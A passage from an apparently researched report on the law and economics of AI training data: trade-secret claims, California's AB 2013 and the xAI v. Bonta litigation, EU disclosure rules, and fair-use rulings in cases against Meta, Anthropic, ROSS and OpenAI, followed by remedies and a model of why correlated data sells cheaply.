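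Much raw data isn't secret. Anyone can download Common Crawl, buy a published book or read Reddit posts. Developers have a much better claim to secrecy for private conversations with users and tasks they commission from experts, because rivals can't get these elsewhere.

Courts have accepted that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, so a list of public sources can qualify. For example, xAI says many developers take legal text from courts' websites, but fewer may think of Justia, a free legal site. However, a rival could probably think of Justia too, and federal law doesn't protect what others can readily find out. A developer's wish to avoid copyright suits is also a weak basis for a claim, because courts look for value to a competitor, and Meta's competitors could download LibGen as easily as Meta did.

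Developers have the strongest claim to secrecy over their mixing proportions and filtering methods. Both are specific, and a rival can't see them by using the model but could apply them at once if it knew them. But a developer that merely copies a published method has no secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, adds that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for exact instructions than for general descriptions, which give less away.

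### California's AB 2013

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 in September 2024. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its own website before it offers a generative AI system, or a substantial update, to Californians. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 topics that the law specifies. A summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets, what the data does for the system, the number and kinds of data points, when the developer collected the data, and when it first used it. It must also say whether the developer

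- bought or licensed the data;
- included material protected by copyright, trademark or patent;
- included personal information;
- included aggregate consumer information;
- cleaned or processed the data, and why;
- used synthetic data.

The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including the first version of ChatGPT. It exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft, or national defence. It has no exemption for small companies, models that anyone can download, or trade secrets. By contrast, SB 53, California's later law on catastrophic risks from AI, lets developers withhold trade secrets.

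AB 2013 mostly stops short of the information with the strongest claim to secrecy:

| Information | Is it a trade secret? | What AB 2013 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Only if rivals can't get it elsewhere | The kinds of data, but no copies |
| List of sources | Sometimes | The sources or owners |
| Mixing proportions | Usually, if unpublished | The number of data points, which can be a range |
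| Filtering method | Usually, if unpublished | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |

Reporting dataset sizes as ranges can leave their proportions very uncertain. If a developer reports 1 to 10 trillion words of web text and 0.1 to 1 trillion words of code, it could have anywhere from 1 to 100 times as much web text as code. Even exact sizes wouldn't reveal the proportions used in training, since a developer can train on some datasets several times and on only part of others.

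The published summaries are very general. OpenAI's covers all its systems at once. According to Popular AI, it sorts the data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The summary says OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary, which it posted the day after it sued, also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

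Meta disclosed far more in its 2023 paper on Llama 1, although no law required it. It gave each collection's share of the training mixture and named Books3, so anyone with a copy of that collection could check whether a particular novel was in it. A novelist can't do this when a developer says only that it trained a model on "public internet data."

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law until the case ended. To get one, it had to show among other things that it was likely to win. It argued that AB 2013 takes its property without payment, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

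The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised confidentiality, could be a taking. Monsanto had no such protection for data it submitted earlier, when no statute promised secrecy, or later, under a law that allowed disclosure. Even for the protected years, the Court did not block disclosure and left the company to claim compensation.

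xAI's more ambitious claim is that AB 2013 is a taking in itself, whatever its purpose, because a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out and publication destroys that right. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won this argument about trade secrets. He also points out that California can present disclosure as a condition of selling in the state, which a company is free to refuse. That answer is weaker for systems already on the market when the law passed.

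Courts decide the more conventional claim by weighing three factors from the Supreme Court case *Penn Central* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner had reasonable expectations when it invested.

xAI says that disclosure would harm it economically because rivals would immediately go after any sources they lacked. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would help them much. On the character of the action, xAI says that consumers care how a model performs and only competitors would use the details. Hattingh replies that the sources can indicate a model's likely biases, and the dates can show where its knowledge is out of date.

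xAI's expectations are the most interesting part of the dispute. It began developing models in spring 2023, and the bill appeared in January 2024. It released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed the law, but Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, when xAI knew that it would have to publish a summary. By the reasoning in *Monsanto*, its claim is much weaker for the later models, except perhaps for data it had already collected.

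xAI says that ordinary trade-secret law gave it a reasonable expectation of secrecy all along. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2002, when it blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. But state trade-secret law also existed before 1972, and it didn't save Monsanto's earliest data.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 without having to settle most of this. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any. It had never said that its datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations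 and hypotheticals". xAI could have been more specific without making its secrets public, because courts can accept such details under seal.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and the result depends largely on how strictly judges test the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary. California wants the even looser test that applies to some factual disclosures about products.

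Musk's social media company, X, had won a similar case in 2024, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, applied strict scrutiny to a law requiring reports on content moderation. Bernal thought AB 2013 was different because it gives people information about a product they may use. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought some consumers could probably use them, but said he had too little evidence on whether the law went further than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which was not enough for an injunction.

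xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its brief argues that "consumer curiosity" is too weak an interest to justify compelled speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answers that the summaries help people compare systems, and that xAI still hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, might have been expected to oppose compelled speech. But in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) it says that accurate information about commercial products deserves only relaxed review, because it helps users decide.

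The level of detail required in a "high-level" summary affects every claim. xAI says it can't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. If California accepts broad descriptions, xAI has little to lose, and the summary it has already posted may well comply, but the public would learn little. The more detail the state can demand, the more useful the law becomes and the stronger xAI's objections are. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

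The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so the constitutional questions may return to Bernal's court, which has paused the case.

A ruling the same month on California's climate laws suggests that the judges could uphold some of AB 2013's 12 topics and block others. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad win for xAI on speech would also threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover safety rather than data, though they expect California to win.

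### The European Union and Britain

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed and should take account of trade secrets.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for developers to describe their training data. Developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content (smaller firms can list fewer). They say whether they have licences from rights holders, but needn't name the rights holders. They give the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Developers can therefore keep the proportions in which they mix their data largely secret, but their list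 of sources much less so.

Developers have had to publish summaries of their training data for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until August 2027 to do so for older ones. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A newspaper may find its own website on such a list, though probably not in a Californian summary, but an essayist who writes on a blogging platform will find only the platform, which millions of other writers share. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, calls the EU summary the only routine source of information for rights holders, who can't inspect the data themselves. He argues that its level of detail suits regulators better than the people who would act on it.

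Britain has no equivalent duty. In 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to add one to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, but the House of Commons rejected it. The resulting Act instead required ministers to report on copyright and AI, including on what developers disclose.

### What a summary achieves

Publishing a summary doesn't help everyone the law is meant to help. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out what each group would need to know. A customer who wants to avoid models trained on personal data needs only an honest statement of whether a model was trained on any. An author needs a way to submit a work and learn whether a model was trained on it, which the paper calls membership access. No current law requires this. An illustrator who reads Grok's summary may get a source and a range of dates to investigate, as Popular AI puts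 it, but no list of drawings.

Even a lookup tool would miss some uses. A search for exact text wouldn't find a translation or a paraphrase, and a novel that isn't in the data as a file might still appear there in hundreds of long quotations.

Shen and colleagues also expect weak enforcement in California. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a developer with 20 systems omitted all 12 required topics for each and a court counted every omission separately, the penalty would be $600,000. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost $1.5 billion. A developer with something to hide may therefore prefer to break the disclosure law. The EU's fine of up to 3% of turnover is a better deterrent, since it could reach €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in turnover.

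Authors can't do much to enforce AB 2013 themselves. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, not just because of the training. They could win a court order or the return of money, but not penalties.

Summaries are also difficult to check. Shen and colleagues compare the problem with American food labels. Although a laboratory can measure vitamins, the Food and Drug Administration found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Nobody can confirm from a model alone that its developer's list of sources is complete. Courts have trouble too. When Meta told magazine publishers suing it that it had trained on just nine issues from a 17-year period, the judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

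An accurate summary can also change nothing. If every model that writes news well has trained on copyrighted articles, a customer who objects has no alternative. Developers may also disclose defensively, by saying that all their datasets may contain copyrighted material. Similarly, when American food makers had to label sesame, more of them reported it as an ingredient because over-reporting carried little risk.

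Shen and colleagues published their paper the month AB 2013 took effect, so these are predictions about the law based on other industries. The summaries from OpenAI and xAI fit the predictions so far. Journalists and researchers may still find the summaries more useful than individual creators do, particularly the EU's lists of websites.

### Telling a regulator in confidence

A developer could instead give a regulator the details it won't publish, including its suppliers' names, mixing proportions and filters. Information remains a trade secret if the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential, so the developer would lose much less. In copyright cases, courts already issue protective orders that let the plaintiffs' side inspect training data without making it public.

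Confidential disclosure would also allow better checks. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, removing certain texts from training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and outsiders currently can't tell whether a developer has done so. A public list of the removed texts could help people find dangerous information, but a regulator could inspect the filter confidentially.

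Hattingh proposes a procedure for disputes over what companies can keep secret in the safety plans that some state laws require. It would suit training data too. The company sends the attorney general everything it wants to withhold, with its reasons. The attorney general can challenge a claim, and the company can defend it or suggest another way to inform the public. A secret would lose its protection if people needed it to understand a catastrophic risk. For training data, a legislature would have to choose a different threshold, because most of what authors want to know is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

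Regulators would need people who can read the filtering code and check it against the data, but Shen and colleagues say that government agencies have few AI experts. The public would also have to trust checks it couldn't see. Authors would benefit directly only if the regulator could answer their questions, for example by searching the confidential records for a title and telling them whether it appears.

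The law would have to specify from the start when a regulator may publish what it receives. Monsanto had also given its data to a regulator in confidence, and the promise of secrecy later entitled the company to claim compensation. A state that now promises AI developers complete confidentiality might have to compensate them if it later decides to publish what they disclosed.

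## What legal rights do data holders have?

Learning that a developer trained on a book helps its author only if the author has a legal right to stop the training or charge for it. Most creators rely on copyright, which lets the owner of a work decide who may copy or distribute it. Training involves copying because a developer must download and store text before a program can learn from it.

Copyright protects only expression, such as the wording of a book, and leaves everyone free to use the facts and ideas in it. Much of what a developer gets from text is therefore unprotected. Nobody owns English word order, the result of a drug trial or the technique of introducing an object early in a novel and bringing it back later. But developers have to copy text to train on it, and copyright gives authors control over copying. How much that control is worth depends mainly on which copying the law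 allows without permission.

### Fair use

In the United States, the main excuse is fair use. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, especially whether it is transformative (it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original) and whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than computer code;
- how much of the work the defendant copied;
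- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The developer has to prove fair use, and market harm usually matters most. Judges also consider what would happen to the market if everyone copied as the defendant did, which helps authors a great deal. Meta's expert estimated that one book changes a model's scores by less than 0.06%, but the market test concerns copying by developers in general, so it is closer to the total value of the data than to the marginal value of one book.

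In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria found Meta's use of the plaintiffs' books to train Llama highly transformative, because people read the books for entertainment or education, while Llama does things like edit emails and write code. Some law professors had argued that training a model on a book is like a person reading one. Chhabria replied that people don't read by predicting missing words billions of times, and that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, whereas Meta made a tool that anyone can use to create something new.

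Meta also argued that it had used only the "functional elements" of the books, which copyright doesn't protect. It relied on cases in which game companies had copied a console's code to learn how to make compatible games. Chhabria disagreed, because the statistics a model learns are about word choice, word order and syntax, which are how writers express ideas. He contrasted Llama with Google Books, a database that would find search terms just as well if the scanned books were gibberish, whereas Llama would work much worse if it were trained on gibberish.

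This argument narrows the gap between what copyright protects and what developers want. A single pattern may belong to nobody, but a developer who needs well-written text is using the quality of the writing. The argument made little difference in *Kadrey*, because the nature of the work rarely decides a case. The amount Meta copied didn't help the authors either. Chhabria thought copying whole books was reasonable because they were more useful for training.

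### Lost licence fees

The authors' main argument about market harm was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Judge Chhabria held that lost licence fees don't count as market harm when the use is transformative, whether or not a market for training licences exists.

He reasoned that counting lost licence fees as market harm would be circular. Suppose a critic quotes four lines of a poem in a review, and the poet says she would have charged $50 for them. If the missing $50 were market harm, every unpaid quotation would cause market harm, and this factor would always favour the poet. The court would be assuming that she had a right to the $50, which is what it is trying to decide.

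The Authors Guild (2025), a US writers' organisation, objected that licensing is how authors make money and that a market for AI training rights already exists, including the platform Created by Humans. Courts have sometimes accepted this kind of argument. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a system for selling permission to photocopy. The court dealt with the circularity by counting only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. But photocopying an article to read it isn't transformative, so the Texaco ruling doesn't contradict Chhabria's.

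When a court finds that training is transformative, the finding favours the developer and also keeps the court from counting authors' lost licensing fees as market harm. Of the kinds of market harm, those fees depend most directly on a book's value as training data.

### Market dilution

Chhabria thought the authors had neglected a much better argument, that a model can damage an author's market without reproducing a sentence, by making it cheap to produce competing books of the same kind. He doubted that this would hurt sales of Agatha Christie's books, but thought it might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. News articles, gardening guides and typical romance novels are probably more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

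Meta and some academics argue that competition from a book that copies nobody's wording is legitimate and shouldn't count as harm. Chhabria answered that a machine-written romance bought instead of a human-written one still replaces it, and that no earlier technology could produce millions of competitors. Scale explains why the harm could be large, but it is less clear why scale would turn lawful competition into something copyright should prevent. A ghostwriter who reads 500 romances and writes 50 more also takes sales from other writers, and owes them nothing. Chhabria's better answer is that the developer, unlike the ghostwriter, had to copy the books to learn from them.

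The theory requires a comparison much like an ablation. Chhabria wrote that a court should compare a model trained on copyrighted books with one trained without them, rather than with a world that has no language models. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright books could write romances almost as well, the copying would have caused little of the damage. Meta made a similar comparison in its experiments with LibGen books, but the reported scores are for reading tests. A court would need to know how much better the books made Llama at writing things people buy.

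Even with that evidence, dilution would be a poor guide to what a particular book is worth to a developer, because dilution depends on how willing readers are to accept a substitute. Someone who wrote a gardening guide could have a strong claim even if the model learned almost nothing from it, and someone who wrote a famous memoir might have no claim even if the model learned a lot from it.

The thirteen authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of dilution. They didn't show that Llama could write whole books, that such books competed with theirs, how many sales they might lose, or what difference the copyrighted training text made. Meta's expert found no visible effect on their sales in the period just after Llama 3 came out. That period was short, but the authors had no figures of their own to counter the finding.

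Chhabria expected other authors to do better in court. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, although a nonprofit developer or one that trained for medical research might win. His ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs. It did not decide their claim that Meta had distributed books by using file-sharing software that can upload pieces of a file while still downloading the rest.

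### Pirated copies in Bartz v. Anthropic

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors whose books Anthropic had used to train Claude. He too found that training was fair use, but he gave market dilution no weight, comparing it to the "explosion of competing works" that might follow from teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little effort.

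The judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and excused them along with it. Alsup considered the uses separately, and Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) sums up his ruling as fair use for training but not for building pirate libraries. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. The Authors Guild agrees with him that the downloads had to be analyzed separately, but rejects his comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren.

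Anthropic settled the case over its library of pirated books before trial. It agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books before lawyers' fees. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic kept its models, and the settlement covers only past conduct.

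The $3,000 is essentially a price for how Anthropic got the books, since Claude would have learned the same things from copies that Anthropic bought and scanned. The pirated library held about seven million files, far more than the settlement covered. Many were duplicates, but a book also needed a timely registration with the US Copyright Office to qualify, which has no bearing on how useful it is for training.

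### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, and the developer lost. The developer, ROSS Intelligence, was a start-up that had built a search engine for court opinions and closed in 2021. According to the Third Circuit's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), ROSS got its training data from contractors, who wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the contractors labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". For many of the questions, they used headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

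ROSS's users saw only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. But the court looked at the purpose of the training, and both Westlaw and ROSS used headnotes to help people find relevant law. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. This didn't help, because the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", unlike necessity, and ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions.

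The headnotes were therefore worth about as much to ROSS as it would have cost to write good questions without them. Copyright protected only part of that value. ROSS's system learned from questions matched to passages, and Westlaw's editors had already done the matching, but the ruling covers 2,243 headnotes whose wording the memo questions followed closely. If the contractors had put every question in their own words, ROSS would probably have had nearly the same training data and a much better defence.

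Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If a point of law can be stated in only a few ways, whoever owns the copyright in a summary of it comes close to owning the point itself.

The courts' treatment of lost licence fees in this case is less clear. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), reversed much of his own earlier opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he counted the threat to Thomson Reuters's opportunities for licensing data as well as the threat to Westlaw's business. Four months later, Chhabria refused to count that kind of loss. Mills reports that the Third Circuit has now ruled out fair use wherever a licensing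 market exists or is emerging. But Brinsa's factor-by-factor analysis of the opinion gives a narrower reason, that ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. Brinsa's reading is more likely right, because Montgomery-Reeves's own summary of the holding mentions direct competition and a similar purpose, not licences.

The ruling binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. It may not help novelists much. Before the appeal was argued, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS's system didn't generate text, that headnotes aren't very creative and that the two companies competed directly. The court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Lawyers still expect its reasoning to be tested almost immediately in the pending AI suits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The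 ruling matters most to a developer that trains a specialised product on data from the company it hopes to replace.

### News and The New York Times

*The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, has much of the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes filings unsealed in September 2026. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, had written that the company's products posed an "existential threat" to publishers and were "largely substitutive". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called its models "excellent at news". Microsoft's figures show that click-through rates to the websites of the *Times* and the *Daily News* were 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine.

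These documents are strong evidence that chatbots replace visits to news sites, but weaker evidence that training causes the loss. Copilot can look up and summarise today's articles on request, and a model that had never trained on the *Times* could do that too. People may also use chatbots for questions that need less follow-up reading. The *Times* can reply that training on its archive made the models good at news, as Brockman's remark suggests, but that does not supply the comparison Chhabria asked for, with a model trained without the copied works.

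A Microsoft executive worried about a "doom loop" that would hurt both the web and the company's models. If readers stop visiting the sites that pay for reporting, developers will have less new reporting to train on. In a fair use analysis, such losses count only as harm to the market for existing works, so the doctrine protects the supply of future data only indirectly.

### Text and data mining in Europe

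The European Union covers training through a copyright exception for text and data mining, which its 2019 copyright directive defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone can copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them, which presumably excludes copies from LibGen, and the owner has not opted out. For online material, owners opt out with a machine-readable notice. Universities and other research organisations can mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

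The opt-out lets owners forbid learning from their works, which copyright ordinarily doesn't let them do. But it has little effect on copies that developers already hold, and one owner's opt-out is worth little unless the owners of similar works opt out too.

Memorised text may fall outside the exception. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It concluded that the model was a copy of the lyrics because its parameters contained them, and that storing whole lyrics goes beyond analysing them. OpenAI disputed the ruling.

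A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because it didn't store them. The evidence in the two cases differed, since ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics and nobody claimed that Stable Diffusion's parameters contained Getty's photographs. If both rulings are right, a developer that stops its model from memorising can avoid this kind of liability and keep nearly all of the general benefit of training. Neither ruling would entitle an author to payment if a model learned to follow a long story from their novel without memorising it.

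Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in Britain. A country's copyright law generally covers only copying done there, so a developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain. Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's, and musicians and writers opposed it.

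The EU rules also don't settle whether training a chatbot counts as copying or, if it does, whether the mining exception covers it. A Hungarian court put both questions to the EU Court of Justice in 2025 in *Like Company v Google*, which began with a chatbot's summary of a news publisher's article.

### Contracts and databases

Contracts can protect data that copyright doesn't. For example, a financial-data company can forbid its subscribers to train on share prices, even though nobody owns the copyright in a price. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't restrict someone who gets the same prices from a leaked file.

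Courts may also refuse to let a company use contracts to get the kind of control that copyright would give it. In 2024 Alsup dismissed claims by Musk's company X against Bright Data, a firm that collects public web data in bulk, reasoning that X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. X had good reason to try this, because a platform often has no copyright in its most valuable data.

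Breaking a website's terms can still matter in a copyright case. Brinsa describes how ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. The Third Circuit said this counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith matters in fair use. US law separately forbids getting around technical barriers such as paywalls. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers included claims under this rule in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026. These claims may appeal to publishers because they concern the barrier and don't depend on how much the articles helped the model.

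EU law also protects databases. A firm that invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it for 15 years. Because the right depends on investment rather than creativity, it covers bare facts. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in 1991 that the effort of compiling a telephone directory doesn't earn copyright.

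The database right depends more on what the holder spent than on what the data is worth, and only some spending counts. In 2004 the EU Court of Justice ruled that spending on creating data doesn't. The British Horseracing Board couldn't use the right to stop a bookmaker from using its lists of races, because it had created the lists while organising the races. A social network could face the same objection if it tried to protect its logs of user activity. The mining exception also applies to this right, so a database owner that hasn't opted out may have no claim against a developer with lawful access.

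### Personal data

Data-protection law gives people rights over information about themselves, whoever holds it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs a legal basis, which need not be consent, to train on personal data. People can object or, in some cases, have their data deleted. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in doing so and that users could opt out.

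Privacy rights protect people from particular uses of information about them, but they don't entitle anyone to a fee. They also give people little bargaining power unless many use them together, because one person's objection has little effect on a model when data from thousands of similar people remains.

The sale of Character.AI, a service on which users talk to fictional companions, involved such rights on a large scale. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Its users' chats could help a developer train a model to hold long conversations, but they can be very intimate. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, TechSpot reported in November. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

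The buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18. The price covers the whole platform, so it doesn't show how much the chats are worth. Officials can use privacy law to contest which data is transferred, but writing the chats doesn't entitle users to a share of the price.

### What a court can award

A data holder who wins a legal claim still has to get compensation, and the available remedies differ greatly in how closely they reflect the data's value to the developer.

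| Remedy | What the amount depends on | Relation to the data's value |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages | Number of works, and the court's view of the conduct | Almost none |
| Notional licence fee | What a willing buyer and seller would have agreed | Closest, if there are comparable deals |
| Developer's profits | The share of profit due to the copying | Close in principle, hard to calculate |
| Deletion of the model | Cost of retraining | Usually far above the value of one work |

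Statutory damages for copyright infringement in the United States run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the holder doesn't have to prove any loss. For the roughly 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement, the total could have been from about $360 million to $72 billion. That range explains why Anthropic paid so much after winning on the question of training. The damages don't depend on what Claude learned from the books, so the holder of a 30-page pamphlet can receive as much as the holder of a 900-page history.

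To set a notional licence fee, a court estimates the price of a deal that never took place, as German courts often do. For a non-fiction book, the court could look at the $5,000 that Microsoft agreed to pay HarperCollins. But real prices depend on what people expect the law to be. If developers believe that training is fair use, they will offer little or nothing for licences, and those low offers then become the evidence of what a licence was worth.

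Chhabria suggested that if the law required licences, developers would have to pay for them or manage with out-of-copyright books, and a developer that chose the older books would show that it didn't need the copyrighted ones very badly. He also expected publishers to start collecting the necessary rights from authors so that they could license many books at once.

Awarding a copyright holder the infringer's profits is difficult because the court must decide how much of the profit came from the copyrighted work. Suppose a model makes $1 billion in profit, and a court accepts that books account for 5% of it. That is $50 million, or $100 each for 500,000 books, which is well below the statutory minimum. If the court instead considers how much profit the developer would have lost without one particular book, the amount is close to zero. US law requires the infringer to prove which part of its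 profit came from other sources, so a developer with poor records could pay much more than $100 per book.

Deleting the model is the most drastic remedy. The US Federal Trade Commission has used it in privacy cases. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures. EU data-protection authorities said in 2024 that they could also order the deletion of unlawfully trained models. In copyright cases, the argument for deletion is strongest if the model itself counts as a copy, as the Munich court held.

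Suppose retraining a model costs $100 million and leaving out one novel makes no difference to the model. A novelist who could have the model destroyed could demand almost $100 million for a book whose marginal value is nearly zero. Chhabria expected that in most cases a developer that lost would keep its model and pay for a licence, and would stop only if it couldn't or wouldn't pay.

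## What sets the price of training data, and who is paid?

Few data holders collect damages. Most get whatever they can negotiate, which is often nothing, and even a successful seller may receive far less than the data is worth to the developer. The law explains part of this gap, but prices would probably be low even if every developer needed permission to use the data, because one person's data often reveals much of the information another person could sell.

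### Why correlated data sells cheaply

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys personal data from users who value their privacy. In the simplest example, the platform wants to estimate a fact about each of two users, such as how much she would spend on a holiday, and makes each a take-it-or-leave-it offer for her data. A user accepts if the payment covers her loss of privacy, which depends on how much more the platform learns about her if she sells than if she doesn't.

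The platform may already know a good deal about one user from the other user's data. If the two facts follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, learning one exactly leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the uncertainty (the variance) about the other. At a correlation of 0.9, 19% remains.

Suppose that knowing either user's fact exactly is worth $100 to the platform, and that Ann values her privacy at $50 and Beth values hers at $200 (these amounts are invented).

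| | Price with no correlation | Price at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | $50 | $9.50 |
| Beth | No sale, since she wants $200 | $38 |
| Platform's total bill | $50 | $47.50 |

If Ann's and Beth's data are uncorrelated, Ann sells and Beth keeps hers private, which is the best outcome for everyone together. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform gets both users' data for less than it would have paid for Ann's alone. Beth accepts $38 for privacy she values at $200, because refusing would protect only 19% of it. Her sale also reveals information about Ann, so Ann's price falls too. The trade leaves the platform $152.50 better off and the two users $202.50 worse off, a net loss of $50.

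In the full model, each user's data measures her only imperfectly, which weakens the effect. But if two users value privacy equally, the platform still pays less in total for both users' data than for one user's once the correlation passes about 0.85. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that a second platform competing for the same users doesn't fix the low prices and can make matters worse. They suggest an intermediary that would remove from each user's data whatever it reveals about others. The spillover isn't always harmful, since in Sun (2026), *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, a firm's disclosure about one customer lowers prices for some similar customers while raising them for others.

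Much the same reasoning seems to apply to authors, though they are usually protecting a market rather than a secret. Once a developer has trained on 500 romances, the author of the next one can do little to prevent machine-written romances by refusing a licence, so she may as well take a small fee.

### When useful data goes unsold

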